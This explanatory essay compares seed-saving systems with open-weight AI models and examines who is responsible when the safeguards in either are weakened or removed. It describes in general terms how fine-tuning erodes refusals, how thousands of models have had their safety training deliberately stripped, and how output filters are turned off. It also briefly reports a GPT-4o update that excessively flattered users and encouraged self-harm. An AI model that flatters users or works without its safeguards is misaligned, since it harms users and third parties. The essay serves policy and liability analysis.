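# Who keeps safeguards intact when seeds and open-weight AI models can be freely modified

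## What happens to safeguards when seeds and AI models are passed on and changed

People can copy, change and pass on both seeds and open-weight AI models. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numerical parameters set during training, anyone can download, run and alter. Farmers have saved and exchanged seed since agriculture began, while developers have shared powerful models this way for only a few years. Both seeds and models may come with safeguards, such as a rule about how to plant an insect-resistant crop or training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. These safeguards can weaken or disappear as people pass on the seed or model, and breeders, AI developers, lawyers and governments disagree about who should be responsible when that happens.

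An originator is the person or body that first releases a seed variety, a genetic trait or a model. A modifier is anyone who changes it afterwards, whether by crossing two kinds of maize or by training a model further. A safeguard is a feature, practice or rule meant to prevent harm from the seed, trait or model. Stewardship is the work of testing, monitoring, renewing approvals and instructing users that continues after release. *Good Stewardship Practices Demonstrate Industry Commitment to Responsible Use of Technology*, from the biotechnology trade association BIO, defines stewardship more broadly, as starting at a product's inception, but most of the dispute concerns what happens after release.

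### How seed travels

A farmer who saves seed keeps part of the harvest and sows it the next season. An open-pollinated variety breeds roughly true as long as its plants pollinate one another, while seed from a hybrid, the first generation of a cross between two inbred lines, gives mixed offspring. Maize pollen drifts on the wind, so varieties in neighbouring plots cross even when farmers don't want them to. Farmers also cross and select plants on purpose. Westengen, Dalle and Mulesa (2023), in *Navigating toward resilient and inclusive seed systems*, describe smallholders mixing local varieties with improved ones from professional breeders and letting in genes from wild relatives, both deliberately and by accident.

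Certified seed from registered outlets is a small part of the seed supply for most food crops in many countries of the Global South. Public and private companies together meet less than 20% of the demand there, according to Westengen and colleagues. Farmers get the rest from their own harvests, from relatives and neighbours, and from local markets. *Dispersal of Transgenes through Maize Seed Systems in Mexico* found that other farmers were the original source of 85.5% of the maize seed lots surveyed in 2002. A later and much smaller study, *Transgene flow in Mexican maize revisited*, found that 37 of 40 volunteers in two communities saved their own seed.

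A genetically modified (GM) crop entered such a system in a village in South Africa's Eastern Cape. In 2001 the seed company Monsanto held demonstration trials there of a maize that makes a toxin against stem-boring caterpillars. Two years later the village joined a government farming programme, and the village chief chose this maize because it was the only commercial variety that anyone had tested locally. Farmers in the programme gave seed to neighbours outside it, and some kept seed back when deliveries came late. For *Detection of Transgenes in Local Maize Varieties of Small-Scale Farmers* (2014), Iversen, Grønsberg and colleagues visited the village in December 2012, four years after the last report of anyone planting the certified seed. They interviewed 26 households, of which more than 80% reused seed and 92% had shared it at some time. One farmer had received seed from about 700 kilometres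 away.

### How a model travels

A model's weights are files, and copying them takes no more skill than copying any other file. Many releases that developers call "open" include little besides the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that the training data and much of the code often stay private. The main website for publishing and downloading models is Hugging Face, which had more than 18 million users and 3 million models in September 2026. Huang (2026) gave these figures in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, when the chipmaker announced its agreement to buy the platform.

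Someone who downloads a model can run it as it is or change it. The usual change is fine-tuning, further training on a small set of new data, such as to make the model better at writing code or answering in Russian. People also compress the weights so the model runs on a cheaper computer, or merge two models into one. The modifier can then publish the result under a new name, with a licence tag and their own description of it (a "model card").

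Chains of modified models can grow long. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, although only eighteen came directly from IBM's model and only two of those had descendants of their own. An organisation that picks up a model late in such a chain may not know how its last modifier trained it, which Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, describe as common. The organisation often has no budget to repeat the safety training either.

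### Built in, placed around, written down

*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, divides the available protections into model-based, scaffolding-based and procedural strategies. Safeguards for seeds can be divided in much the same way. A safeguard can be part of the seed or model itself, part of the arrangements around it, or written in a document that goes with it, and how it gets lost depends largely on which of these it is.

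Genetic containment is a safeguard built into seed. A breeder might alter a plant so that its grain is sterile and the trait cannot pass to another generation. Similarly, a developer can train an AI model on examples until it refuses requests for help with tasks such as making a weapon. Built-in safeguards go with every copy and work even if the holder has never heard of them, but changing a seed or model can also change its safeguard. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights on which a model's refusals depend, and *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reviews research indicating that even harmless training data can weaken those refusals. However, Han and Takahashi found lower average safety in one family of publicly shared fine-tunes and no average drop in another. Crossing can have a similar effect in plants. When insect-resistant maize crosses with a local variety, the offspring may make less of the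 insect-killing toxin, and Iversen and colleagues warn that low doses could help insects evolve resistance faster.

Other safeguards are separate from the seed or model. A refuge is a planting of ordinary crop near an insect-resistant one, which slows the spread of resistant insects. Saved seed doesn't come with a refuge, so the next grower has to know about the duty to plant one and set land aside for it. An output filter is a separate program that checks a model's answers and blocks harmful ones. Anyone who downloads the model can leave the filter switched off, a step that Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) call trivial in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The UK AI Security Institute still recommends filters against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as a ready-made part for companies that build products on the model.

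The written safeguards are permits, labels and licences. South African law requires a permit for every activity with a GM organism. The permit holder must record where the crop grows and teach and monitor the farmers, and each buyer must sign a licence agreement promising to respect the permit's conditions. The seed company Corteva Agriscience therefore tells South African growers to sign its Technology Use Agreement before they obtain or plant the seed. For an AI model, the written safeguards are the model card and the licence, which may forbid certain uses.

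In the Eastern Cape, licence agreements and labels failed to inform smallholders of the safeguards for GM maize. Shop attendants had not heard of the licence agreement, so they did not ask smallholders to sign it. Iversen and colleagues also saw retailers repack certified maize into small, affordable bags. The maize was genetically modified for both herbicide tolerance and insect resistance, but the new labels mentioned only herbicide tolerance. The omitted trait was the one that required growers to plant a refuge, so buyers of the small bags had no way to learn of this duty.

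Similarly, Laufer and colleagues found that licences on Hugging Face tend to become more permissive as models are passed on and modified, at times departing from the parent model's terms. Model cards get shorter, and about a third of models have none. These findings come from the models' descriptions, so they are evidence about written safeguards but provide little evidence about how the models behave. Even a licence that is kept may do little to restrict how a model is used. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited.

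### Why responsibility is hard to place

The originator of a seed or model has most of the knowledge about it but very little control over it after release. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, because nobody can withdraw the copies people already have. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes its own models, also calls release irreversible in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) and argues for testing and staged access beforehand.

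Once a seed or model is passed on, the person who modifies it controls whether its safeguards are kept, and may not know they exist. One woman in the Eastern Cape village grew what she thought was local white maize, but it carried the insect-resistance trait. She bought no seed in town, reused her own and occasionally asked friends and neighbours for some. Other people know about the safeguards and ignore them. Earlier research in the same village found farmers who kept reusing GM seed even though they confirmed they had been told not to. People also openly remove safeguards from AI models, apparently on a considerable scale. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers deliberately removed the safety training.

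The harm often falls on people who had no part in the exchange. Resistant insects spread beyond the farm that skipped its refuge. A grower can lose a contract for non-GM maize because of pollen from a neighbour's crop. Casper and colleagues report that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Because whoever saves money or trouble by dropping a safeguard seldom suffers the consequences, appealing to self-interest alone will not keep it in place.

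Others besides the originator and the modifier may also share the blame. Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, lists them in his essay *Responsibility follows control*: the repository that hosts the weights, the company that builds a product and decides which data and tools the model can access, and the user. Each could have prevented a different part of the harm. The equivalents in a seed supply chain are the retailer who repacks the bag and the agency that runs the farming programme.

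### Seed-sharing rules are mostly about something else

Most legal rules for sharing seed deal with access and ownership rather than keeping safeguards intact. Under the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture (the Plant Treaty), samples of many crops are shared under a fixed contract, the Standard Material Transfer Agreement (SMTA). It covers who may have the material, what a recipient may claim as intellectual property, and how to share the profits. Under open-source seed pledges, recipients are asked to leave the seed, and whatever they breed from it, free for others to use.

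The strict safety rules apply to GM crops, which companies generally sell under patents and contracts that forbid farmers to save or share the seed. Seed that is freely shared but also carries a heavy safety duty is therefore rare. In Bangladesh, public breeders released insect-resistant aubergine in varieties whose seed farmers may save, with an instruction to plant a refuge. The Eastern Cape village is another example, though only because its farmers treated restricted seed as if it were unrestricted.

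Open-weight model licences often let anyone change and republish a model while forbidding harmful uses. This affects how much the seed record can prove. If SMTA terms reach the tenth recipient, that is good evidence that contract terms can be passed on, but the few mixed cases are much more direct evidence of whether that recipient would also carry out a burdensome safety practice.

### Where the comparison breaks down

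Seeds spread and change without anyone deciding that they should, and nobody chose to put a GM trait into the white maize in the Eastern Cape. But a model changes only when somebody modifies it. Someone who fine-tunes a model may weaken its refusals without meaning to or noticing, but they chose to train it and could have tested it afterwards. It is therefore more reasonable to expect them to test the model than to expect a farmer downwind of another's field to test their seed.

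AI models pass through generations much faster than seed. Seed needs land and a growing season for every generation, which gives regulators years to notice a problem. Granite 3.1 reached five generations within a year of its release, while maize with one season a year would need about five years. A trait in maize also thins out as the crop mixes with other varieties. The two Eastern Cape samples with unsuspected insect resistance contained only an estimated 1 to 5% GM material. Copying a model, by contrast, costs almost nothing, and each copy is identical to its source, so it refuses or fails to refuse the same requests. On average, other users repackaged each of the deliberately altered models in the 10a Labs count 2.4 times, often under separate accounts and on separate sites, so taking down the original does not remove the model.

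GM crops are easier to detect because they carry known stretches of DNA. Iversen and colleagues tested for one called *p35s*, which switches on the inserted gene in many GM plants. They found it in one of 796 maize leaves and in five of 20 household seed samples. Three of those five came from seed that the farmers knew to be herbicide-tolerant, and two came from farmers who did not know their seed carried a GM trait. The laboratory identified the trait in all five seed samples but could not establish how insect resistance had got into the last two. Old programme seed, a neighbour's pollen and a mix-up at the shop were all possible, so the tests did not show who was responsible.

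Researchers are working on an equivalent for models. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to the text it trained on, and the model's descendants should inherit part of that increase. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses this to work out which model descends from which. The UK AI Security Institute compares such tracing methods to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, because both are useful even though people can evade them with some effort. An investigator also needs access to the suspect model, and a model on a private computer is harder to sample than maize in an open field.

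The most important difference is probably intent. A farmer who skips a refuge saves land and trouble but gains nothing from resistant insects. Some people who modify AI models want to remove the safeguard, and they publish the result for others who want the same. Their 3,471 models are roughly one in a thousand of the more than 3 million on Hugging Face, but a person looking for an unguarded model needs to find only one. The history of refuges is therefore useful for understanding how ignorance, cost and inconvenience weaken safeguards, but much less useful for understanding sabotage.

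### Four views of who should answer

One view is that whoever modifies a seed or model should answer for the change, because they chose it and were best placed to test the result. Others put the responsibility on the originator, because release is the last moment at which anyone controls every copy. Buytaert and many regulators want the law to divide the duties along the chain, so that each party answers for the decisions it controls. Others would bind every holder through a pass-on condition, a licence term that each recipient must impose on the next.

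## The view that whoever makes the change should answer for it

When a breeder crosses a variety or a developer fine-tunes a model, the originator is usually elsewhere and may never hear of it. The modifier chooses the parent plants or the training data, can test the result, and can decide not to pass it on. If courts made the originator pay for a bad result, they would penalize someone who could not have prevented the harm and give the modifier, who could have, little reason to be careful.

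People who give things away also can't charge for the risk. A seed company can raise its prices to cover lawsuits or turn away a careless customer, but a public genebank that hands out free samples can do neither. If it had to insure against everything later breeders might do, its safest course would be to stop sharing seed. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary, applies similar reasoning to models. Developers had by then shared more than 140,000 derivatives of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Several US states had tried to make the original developers liable when third parties misuse or modify their models. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse and suspend accounts, but one that releases them would face a liability with no obvious limit and no clear way to comply.

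### Shared seed under the Plant Treaty

Seed exchange is the largest trial of terms like these. Nnadozie, the Plant Treaty's secretary, points out that no country has all the crop diversity its agriculture needs. Breeders therefore depend on samples from abroad. The conference of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted the treaty in 2001 after seven years of negotiations. The treaty took effect in 2004 and had 154 parties by July 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). Its shared pool, the Multilateral System, covers 35 crop genera and 29 forage species.

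An Asian research institute that wants Andean potatoes from this pool accepts the SMTA, and the genebank sends the samples. Neither side may vary the contract's terms, as FAO's *The Standard Material Transfer Agreement* explains. According to FAO's *Report on Implementation and Operations of the Multilateral System* (2025), providers in 69 countries had reported 116,763 of these contracts by August 2025, with recipients in 189 countries. The report also counts more than 7 million samples transferred.

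The contract, FAO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreement* (2006), puts nearly all responsibility for safety on the recipient. Under Article 9.1, the provider does not warrant that the material is safe, viable or genetically pure, or that the data sent with it are correct. It warrants plant health only as described in any attached phytosanitary certificate, an official statement about pests and diseases. The recipient "assumes full responsibility" for obeying its own country's quarantine rules and its biosafety rules, which are meant to prevent harm from living modified organisms. If a maize sample turned out to carry a stray GM trait, the recipient could not complain that the genebank had broken a promise of purity, and would have to deal with its own regulator.

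Article 5a requires the provider to supply samples quickly, free or at minimal cost, and "without the need to track individual accessions" (distinct samples in a collection). Providers must report the contracts they sign to the treaty's Governing Body, so the treaty's officials can learn who signed for a sample, but providers do not have to track how it is used in breeding. Instead, Article 6.9 requires the recipient to share all non-confidential information from research and development on the material.

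Article 6.4 sets where a holder's responsibility ends. If a genebank sends wheat to a breeder in Kenya, who later passes some of it to a university in India, the breeder must use a new SMTA with the same terms and notify the Governing Body. After that, the breeder has "no further obligations" regarding what the university does. The same limit applies under Article 6.5 if the breeder has crossed the wheat and sends an unfinished line, but the new SMTA must identify the shared material in the line's ancestry. Once a breeder puts a finished variety on sale, the SMTA may require a payment, but it does not require the farmers who buy the seed to sign anything.

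FAO can enforce these terms as the contract's "third party beneficiary", a body that has rights under a contract between two others. It acts on behalf of the treaty's shared system, and can demand information and samples and start a dispute that may end in binding arbitration. A neighbour whose crop suffers because a recipient was careless has no such right under the SMTA and would have to rely on national law.

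The volume of exchange is good evidence that people will share seed on a very large scale when recipients carry the risk. Nnadozie credits the standard terms with lowering the cost of each deal and building trust. The volume is weaker evidence that the liability clause made the difference, because no comparable system has run with providers liable. Counts of contracts and samples also don't show how often a recipient caused harm. The terms have lasted even though the payment side of the system has disappointed its members. IISD, a sustainable development institute, reports that twelve years of talks on reform ended without agreement in Lima in November 2025. *Seed Treaty* (Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel, 2025) reports that developing countries rejected proposed amendments to the SMTA at that meeting.

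Article 9.1 also requires the recipient to obey quarantine and biosafety law, so its effectiveness depends on that law and the officials who enforce it. Officials can stop a packet of foreign seed at the border and grow it under observation before releasing it, but no quarantine officer inspects a model's weights when someone downloads them. Copying the SMTA's clause into a model licence would relieve the originator of responsibility in the same way without providing a regulator to oversee the recipient.

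### Laboratory material and permissive licences

Biologists adopted similar terms a decade before the SMTA. *The Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement* (1995) is a standard American contract under which universities and other non-profit organisations exchange research material such as cell lines. It states that the material is experimental and may be hazardous, and it excludes all warranties. The recipient assumes liability for damage from its use, storage or disposal of the material. The provider remains liable only where its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct caused the loss, an exception that the SMTA's warranty clause lacks.

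The agreement also has definitions that would be useful for models. "Progeny" are unmodified descendants, such as a cell grown from a cell. "Unmodified derivatives" are functional parts or products of the original, such as a protein that its DNA encodes. "Modifications" are things the recipient creates that contain the original material. The recipient owns the modification, while the provider still owns the original material inside it. Under these definitions, an exact copy of a model would be progeny and a fine-tuned version would be a modification, however little training it took. A compressed copy is harder to classify because it has not been trained on anything new, but its weights differ from the original's and its refusals may too. If modifiers are to answer for their changes, someone has to decide whether compression counts as a modification.

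As a precedent for free sharing, though, the 1995 agreement is much weaker than the SMTA. The recipient may use the material only in one scientist's laboratory, needs written consent to pass it to a colleague elsewhere in the same organisation, and must refer outside requests to the provider. The recipient may give modifications to other non-profit organisations for research and teaching, under terms that protect the provider at least as well, but needs the provider's consent for commercial transfers. The provider gives up most of the liability but keeps much of the control over where the material goes. Under the SMTA the provider gives up both liability and control, as does anyone who publishes a model's weights.

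Many original developers of open-weight models use licences written for ordinary software. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the work if they keep the copyright and licence notice. It provides the work "as is" and excludes the authors' liability for any claim or damages. *Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, mentions MIT-licensed weights in connection with GLM 5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026.

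The Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss-120b, is longer and closer in spirit to the SMTA. Whoever holds the work is solely responsible for judging whether it is appropriate to use or redistribute it, and takes on the risks of doing so. Anyone who modifies the work must mark the files they have changed. Anyone who passes it on may offer a warranty, but only in their own name, and must protect earlier contributors against any resulting claims. The licence excludes contributors' liability except where the law requires otherwise, as it may for deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

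Neither licence requires a modifier to test anything. A person who fine-tunes a model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, marks the changed files and republishes it has complied with Apache 2.0. These disclaimers cover what the recipient can claim from the originator, but not whether the recipient owes care to anyone else. They bind only the people who accept them, so a stranger harmed by a modified model can still sue the originator. Courts then have to decide how much the modification matters, as they have done with factory machines whose owners removed the guards.

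### How supporters apply the argument to AI

Buytaert makes a careful version of this argument in *Responsibility follows control*, using the web-publishing software Drupal as the example. The owner of a fraudulent website built with Drupal is responsible for the fraud. The Drupal project is not responsible merely because someone used its code, but it is responsible for what it controls. When someone reports a security flaw, Drupal's security team keeps the report private while it prepares a fix, then publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade. Buytaert would apply the same principle to AI, making a model's creator responsible for testing it and for the decision to release it.

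This is narrower than the SMTA's position, since a provider under Article 9.1 promises nothing about safety. Buytaert also assigns file integrity and records of origin to the sites that distribute models, permissions to the companies that build products, and deliberate misuse to users. Oddly, this closing list omits anyone who fine-tunes a model and republishes it. The principle suggests that fine-tuners should test what they publish, because they control their own training and release. The comparison with Drupal is less helpful here, because a site owner can usually install a security fix in an afternoon, whereas a corrected model is a new set of weights, and everyone who had fine-tuned the old one would have to repeat that work.

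Buytaert accepts that publishing a very dangerous model could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control. A government could then block the release, but only with clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other available tools. There would also have to be clear evidence that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger, and that people wouldn't just get the same thing from another country or channel. "Catastrophic" here means mass casualties or comparable damage to whole systems, not ordinary fraud and abuse. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had crossed this threshold, but expected one to do so eventually.

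The test would be very hard to meet. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A closed model will therefore often have had a dangerous ability for months before an open-weight model gains it, and the open release may seem to add little if one ignores the monitoring that comes with a closed model. The question about other channels is harder still, since any one government can expect somebody abroad to publish something similar. If every government reasons this way, none will block a release that all would prefer to stop.

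Industry support for open weights is broad. On 24 July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, a coalition published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia and Microsoft led the coalition, according to Fortune (2026). The letter started with 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, and had 235 by early August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Google and OpenAI joined within days, but Anthropic had not signed by 27 July, when Axios published *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

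The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They answer that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that more people examining a model will find more of its flaws. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and no premature restrictions. The letter reads mainly as a case against bans, and the signatories do not propose who should pay when a modified version causes such harm. Many of them sell chips, cloud services or products that open-weight models make more useful, so they have a commercial interest in keeping the original developer's burden light.

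Leading AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbor, a provision that shields them from legal penalties, so that they can cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law. Their in-house lawyers currently find the law too unclear to let researchers contact counterparts at rival companies, according to Just Security. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer (Manhattan Institute, October 2026), proposes that any company claiming the safe harbor commit to releasing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, each after it has passed independent risk evaluations.

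The name "safe harbor" can mislead, because this one covers antitrust law and would not protect a company from a lawsuit over what someone did with a modified copy. It is relevant here because the originator must let outsiders evaluate the model before release to qualify. R Street Institute's *R Street report calls for federal guidelines, liability shield* describes a report in which Haiman Wong proposes a separate protection for open-source AI, a shield against liability itself. Wong's shield would come much closer to giving originators by statute what Article 9.1 gives genebanks by contract.

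### Modifiers nobody can find, or who have nothing to pay with

Holding modifiers responsible deters only people who expect to be found and have something to lose. A signed SMTA carries the recipient's name and address and the name of the official who accepted it. But someone using an invented username can download a model, strip out its refusals and republish it. 10a Labs found that other users then repackage such models. This makes the original modifier even harder to identify.

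Some modifiers are easy to find but have no money. Lawyers call such a person "judgment-proof" because a victim can win the case and still collect nothing. A student who publishes a fine-tuned model could hardly pay for the damage from a serious cyberattack. The Eastern Cape smallholders who saved GM maize could not have compensated a commercial grower for a lost contract. Some of them also did not know what they were growing, which raises a problem of fairness, because the argument from control assumes that the modifier knew there was something to control.

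Malicious modifiers are the hardest case for this view. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues developers can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse after release. Amodei later denied wanting a ban and supported mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. MacCarthy, writing in Tech Policy Press in August 2026, agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt their developers from reducing foreseeable risks. On this argument, publishing the weights is a business decision, and a company should not be able to shed its duties by making it. If an originator can predict that strangers will remove a safeguard within days, those strangers should not be the only ones to answer for its removal.

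Supporters of modifier responsibility reply that a model's safeguards are seldom the only thing stopping a malicious person from causing a disaster. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* lists other barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: the need for practical expertise, laboratory access, materials and equipment, and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It adds that closed models can supply much of the same text and that foreign open models will stay available whatever US policy does to American developers. AI Frontiers similarly points to banks that block payments, social media platforms that moderate content and fertiliser sellers who control access to explosive ingredients. All of these can act without knowing who modified a model.

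This reply is strongest for weapons that somebody has to build. It is much weaker where the model's output is itself the harm or nearly so, as with synthetic child sexual abuse images or code that breaks into a computer, because neither needs a laboratory or a delivery of materials. AI Frontiers also judged in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but less than a year later the industry letter assumed that attackers use advanced AI.

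The point about foreign models bears on whether to block a release, but much less on what an originator should do before one. Supporters have already made concessions on the latter. AI Frontiers would accept, if necessary, a requirement for outside evaluation and a documented release decision that accounts for foreseeable risks. Buytaert leaves testing with the creator, and the Manhattan Institute makes it a condition of the bargain. Such testing is a heavier duty than any genebank has under the SMTA. But even if the originator tested properly, making the modifier alone responsible leaves the victim uncompensated when the modifier can't be traced or has no money.

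## The view that the originator should answer for what release makes possible

Victims who get nothing from a modifier will look to the company that released the model, which is easy to find and usually has some money. The better reason to make the company pay is that it chose to release the model when it could predict much of what would follow. Wealth alone would be a poor reason, since it would apply equally to a rich bystander.

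### The last point of control

The argument begins with the fact that nobody can undo a release. Developers can also foresee that people will remove the safeguards from a capable new model, because modifiers have already published thousands of models without their safety training. Foreseeability matters because negligence law generally requires people to guard only against harms they could reasonably have anticipated. A harm can be foreseeable even if the developer does not know who will remove the safeguards or when.

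Before release, the originator also knows more about the hazard than anyone else. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has drafted model bills for US states. One contains a finding that leading developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, training data, evaluation results and control mechanisms, and are therefore best placed to prevent harm. That claim is too strong for an open-weight model after release, when anyone can test the model, but before release outsiders can test only what the developer lets them see.

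Testing once before release can also spare thousands of modifiers and their victims from discovering the same danger separately. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. They found that it still fell short of o3, an older closed OpenAI model. Researchers who test this way assume that someone will remove the model's refusals, and they measure what a malicious user could then do with it.

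If this is right, release is the last point at which one party can prevent the harm cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider". Before release, that is usually the originator.

American courts often make a similar comparison to decide whether someone was negligent. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the reduction in the probability of harm, and L the size of the loss, skipping the precaution is negligent when B < P × L. Suppose that testing a model costs $2 million and would lower the chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by half a percentage point. The expected saving is $5 million, so a developer who skipped the test would be negligent. Withholding the model is a far greater burden than testing it, because everyone who would have used it harmlessly loses it too. Withholding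 may also prevent little harm if an equally capable model is already available. The argument therefore supports testing much more strongly than it supports keeping weights private.

A developer could not excuse skipping tests by pointing out that its competitors skip them too. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it.

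Kierans and colleagues also draw on nuclear power, where an operator with inadequate security remains liable for harm that third parties cause. They conclude that AI companies should stay responsible for downstream harm even when other people misuse their systems. The comparison is imperfect, because a nuclear operator still has the plant and can hire more guards, while the developer of an open-weight model no longer controls it. Supporters of originator responsibility would answer that the developer chose to give up that control.

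Nuclear law also offers a reply to the complaint that originators would face unlimited liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American operators' liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. A similar cap would let an AI developer insure itself, but someone else would have to bear any losses above the cap because, as Kierans and colleagues point out, capping liability does not limit the damage.

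### Whether giving a model away should matter

In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science, rejects the common assumption that a developer who shares a model for free should be exempt from liability. Choi traces the idea to charitable immunity, a doctrine courts have largely abandoned. American courts once stopped patients from suing charitable hospitals for negligence, partly to protect donated money. They began to drop the rule in the 1940s, and New York's highest court did so in 1957 in *Bing v. Thunig*, a case brought by a patient burned during surgery. Choi accepts that people who donate code or models mean well and do a lot of good, but argues that the usual reasons for requiring due care still apply to them, just as they apply to a hospital.

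An earlier article by Choi (2025), *Tainted Source Code*, compares donated code with donated food and blood. Under common law, which judges develop case by case, giving food away instead of selling it does not change liability. Legislatures have since given donors some protection. A 1996 federal law shields people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent or intend harm. The biologists' 1995 agreement has much the same rule for research material. A similar rule for AI would protect developers who tested carefully but missed something, though those who ignored clear signs of danger could still be held liable.

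The food comparison works best for a model that was already dangerous when its developer released it. If someone else later removes its refusals, the model is more like a good meal that a stranger has poisoned. Choi's argument rules out a blanket exemption for open models, but a victim would still have to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the harm. The closest precedents on causation concern factory and kitchen machines.

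### What courts have decided about removed guards

Gerald Robinson, a teenage factory worker, caught his hand in a plastic-moulding machine made by Reed-Prentice. The machine had a safety gate and would not run while the gate was open. Robinson's employer, which moulded beads onto nylon cord, had cut a hole in the gate so the cord could pass through. A jury put 40% of the responsibility on Reed-Prentice and the rest on the employer.

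In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court reversed the verdict against the manufacturer. It held that a manufacturer is not liable, in negligence or under strict product liability, when someone substantially alters a product after sale and the alteration causes the injury, even if the manufacturer could foresee the alteration. Manufacturers have to sell a safe product, but they don't have to design safety features that nobody can get around.

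Applied to a model, this is a serious problem for the last-point-of-control argument. The refusals correspond to the gate, and fine-tuning them away corresponds to cutting the hole, so the originator would win no matter how predictable the removal was. A victim's lawyer could reply that refusals a stranger can remove in an afternoon never made the model safe. The lawyer might also cite *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), about a forklift with a detachable overhead guard. The same court let that claim go ahead because there was evidence that the manufacturer had deliberately built the forklift to work without it. Developers of open-weight models intend people to modify them, but few intend people to remove the refusals, and a court could reasonably rule for either side.

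*Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) gives victims another way to sue. Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old worker in a grocery store's meat department, lost his right hand and part of his forearm in a grinder. Hobart had sold the machine with a guard in 1961, but someone had removed the guard before the accident. The machine carried no warning against using it without one. Hobart knew that many buyers took the guards off, and in 1962 it began putting warnings on its grinders.

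Because the guard was missing, *Robinson* barred a claim that Hobart had designed the grinder badly. But New York's highest court held that Hobart might still be liable for failing to warn. Adding a warning is much easier than redesigning a machine, and a manufacturer is often well placed to learn how customers misuse its products. The duty to warn can also arise after the sale, depending on factors such as how easily the manufacturer can reach its customers.

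The case then returned to a federal appeals court, where Calabresi, by then a judge, wrote the opinion upholding a verdict against Hobart. Anyone can see that a meat grinder is dangerous, but a new worker may not know that a guard exists or that they can ask for one. The jury had held Hobart responsible for only 5% of the employer's and manufacturer's combined share.

For an AI developer, *Liriano* suggests a duty to warn modifiers that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and that they should test the model again afterwards. The warning would cost little and would help a small company that changes a model without understanding the risk. It would not stop someone who removes the refusals on purpose, because that person already knows fine-tuning can do this. A warning also has to reach whoever modifies the model. Hobart could fix a label to the grinder, but people often shorten or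 drop model cards when they republish models.

Both decisions apply New York law to physical machines. The Future of Life Institute complains that existing product liability rules have given inconsistent results for software and AI, so a court elsewhere might not treat a model's weights as a product. An ordinary negligence claim does not require the weights to be a product. Choi (2024) argues in *Shifting the focus of AI liability from the systems to the builders* that courts can allow such claims against AI developers without new legislation.

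### From California's SB 1047 to the SAFE AI Act

California nearly wrote originator responsibility into law in 2024. SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to keep these models from causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would also have forbidden releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm.

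These duties extended to "covered model derivatives", which included exact copies and most fine-tuned versions. A fine-tuner became the responsible developer only by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. If a student had spent a few hundred dollars removing a model's refusals, the result would still have been a derivative of the original company's model. The company would not have been automatically liable for what the student's version did, but it would have had to show that it took reasonable care over a foreseeable change, which is more than a manufacturer must do under *Robinson*.

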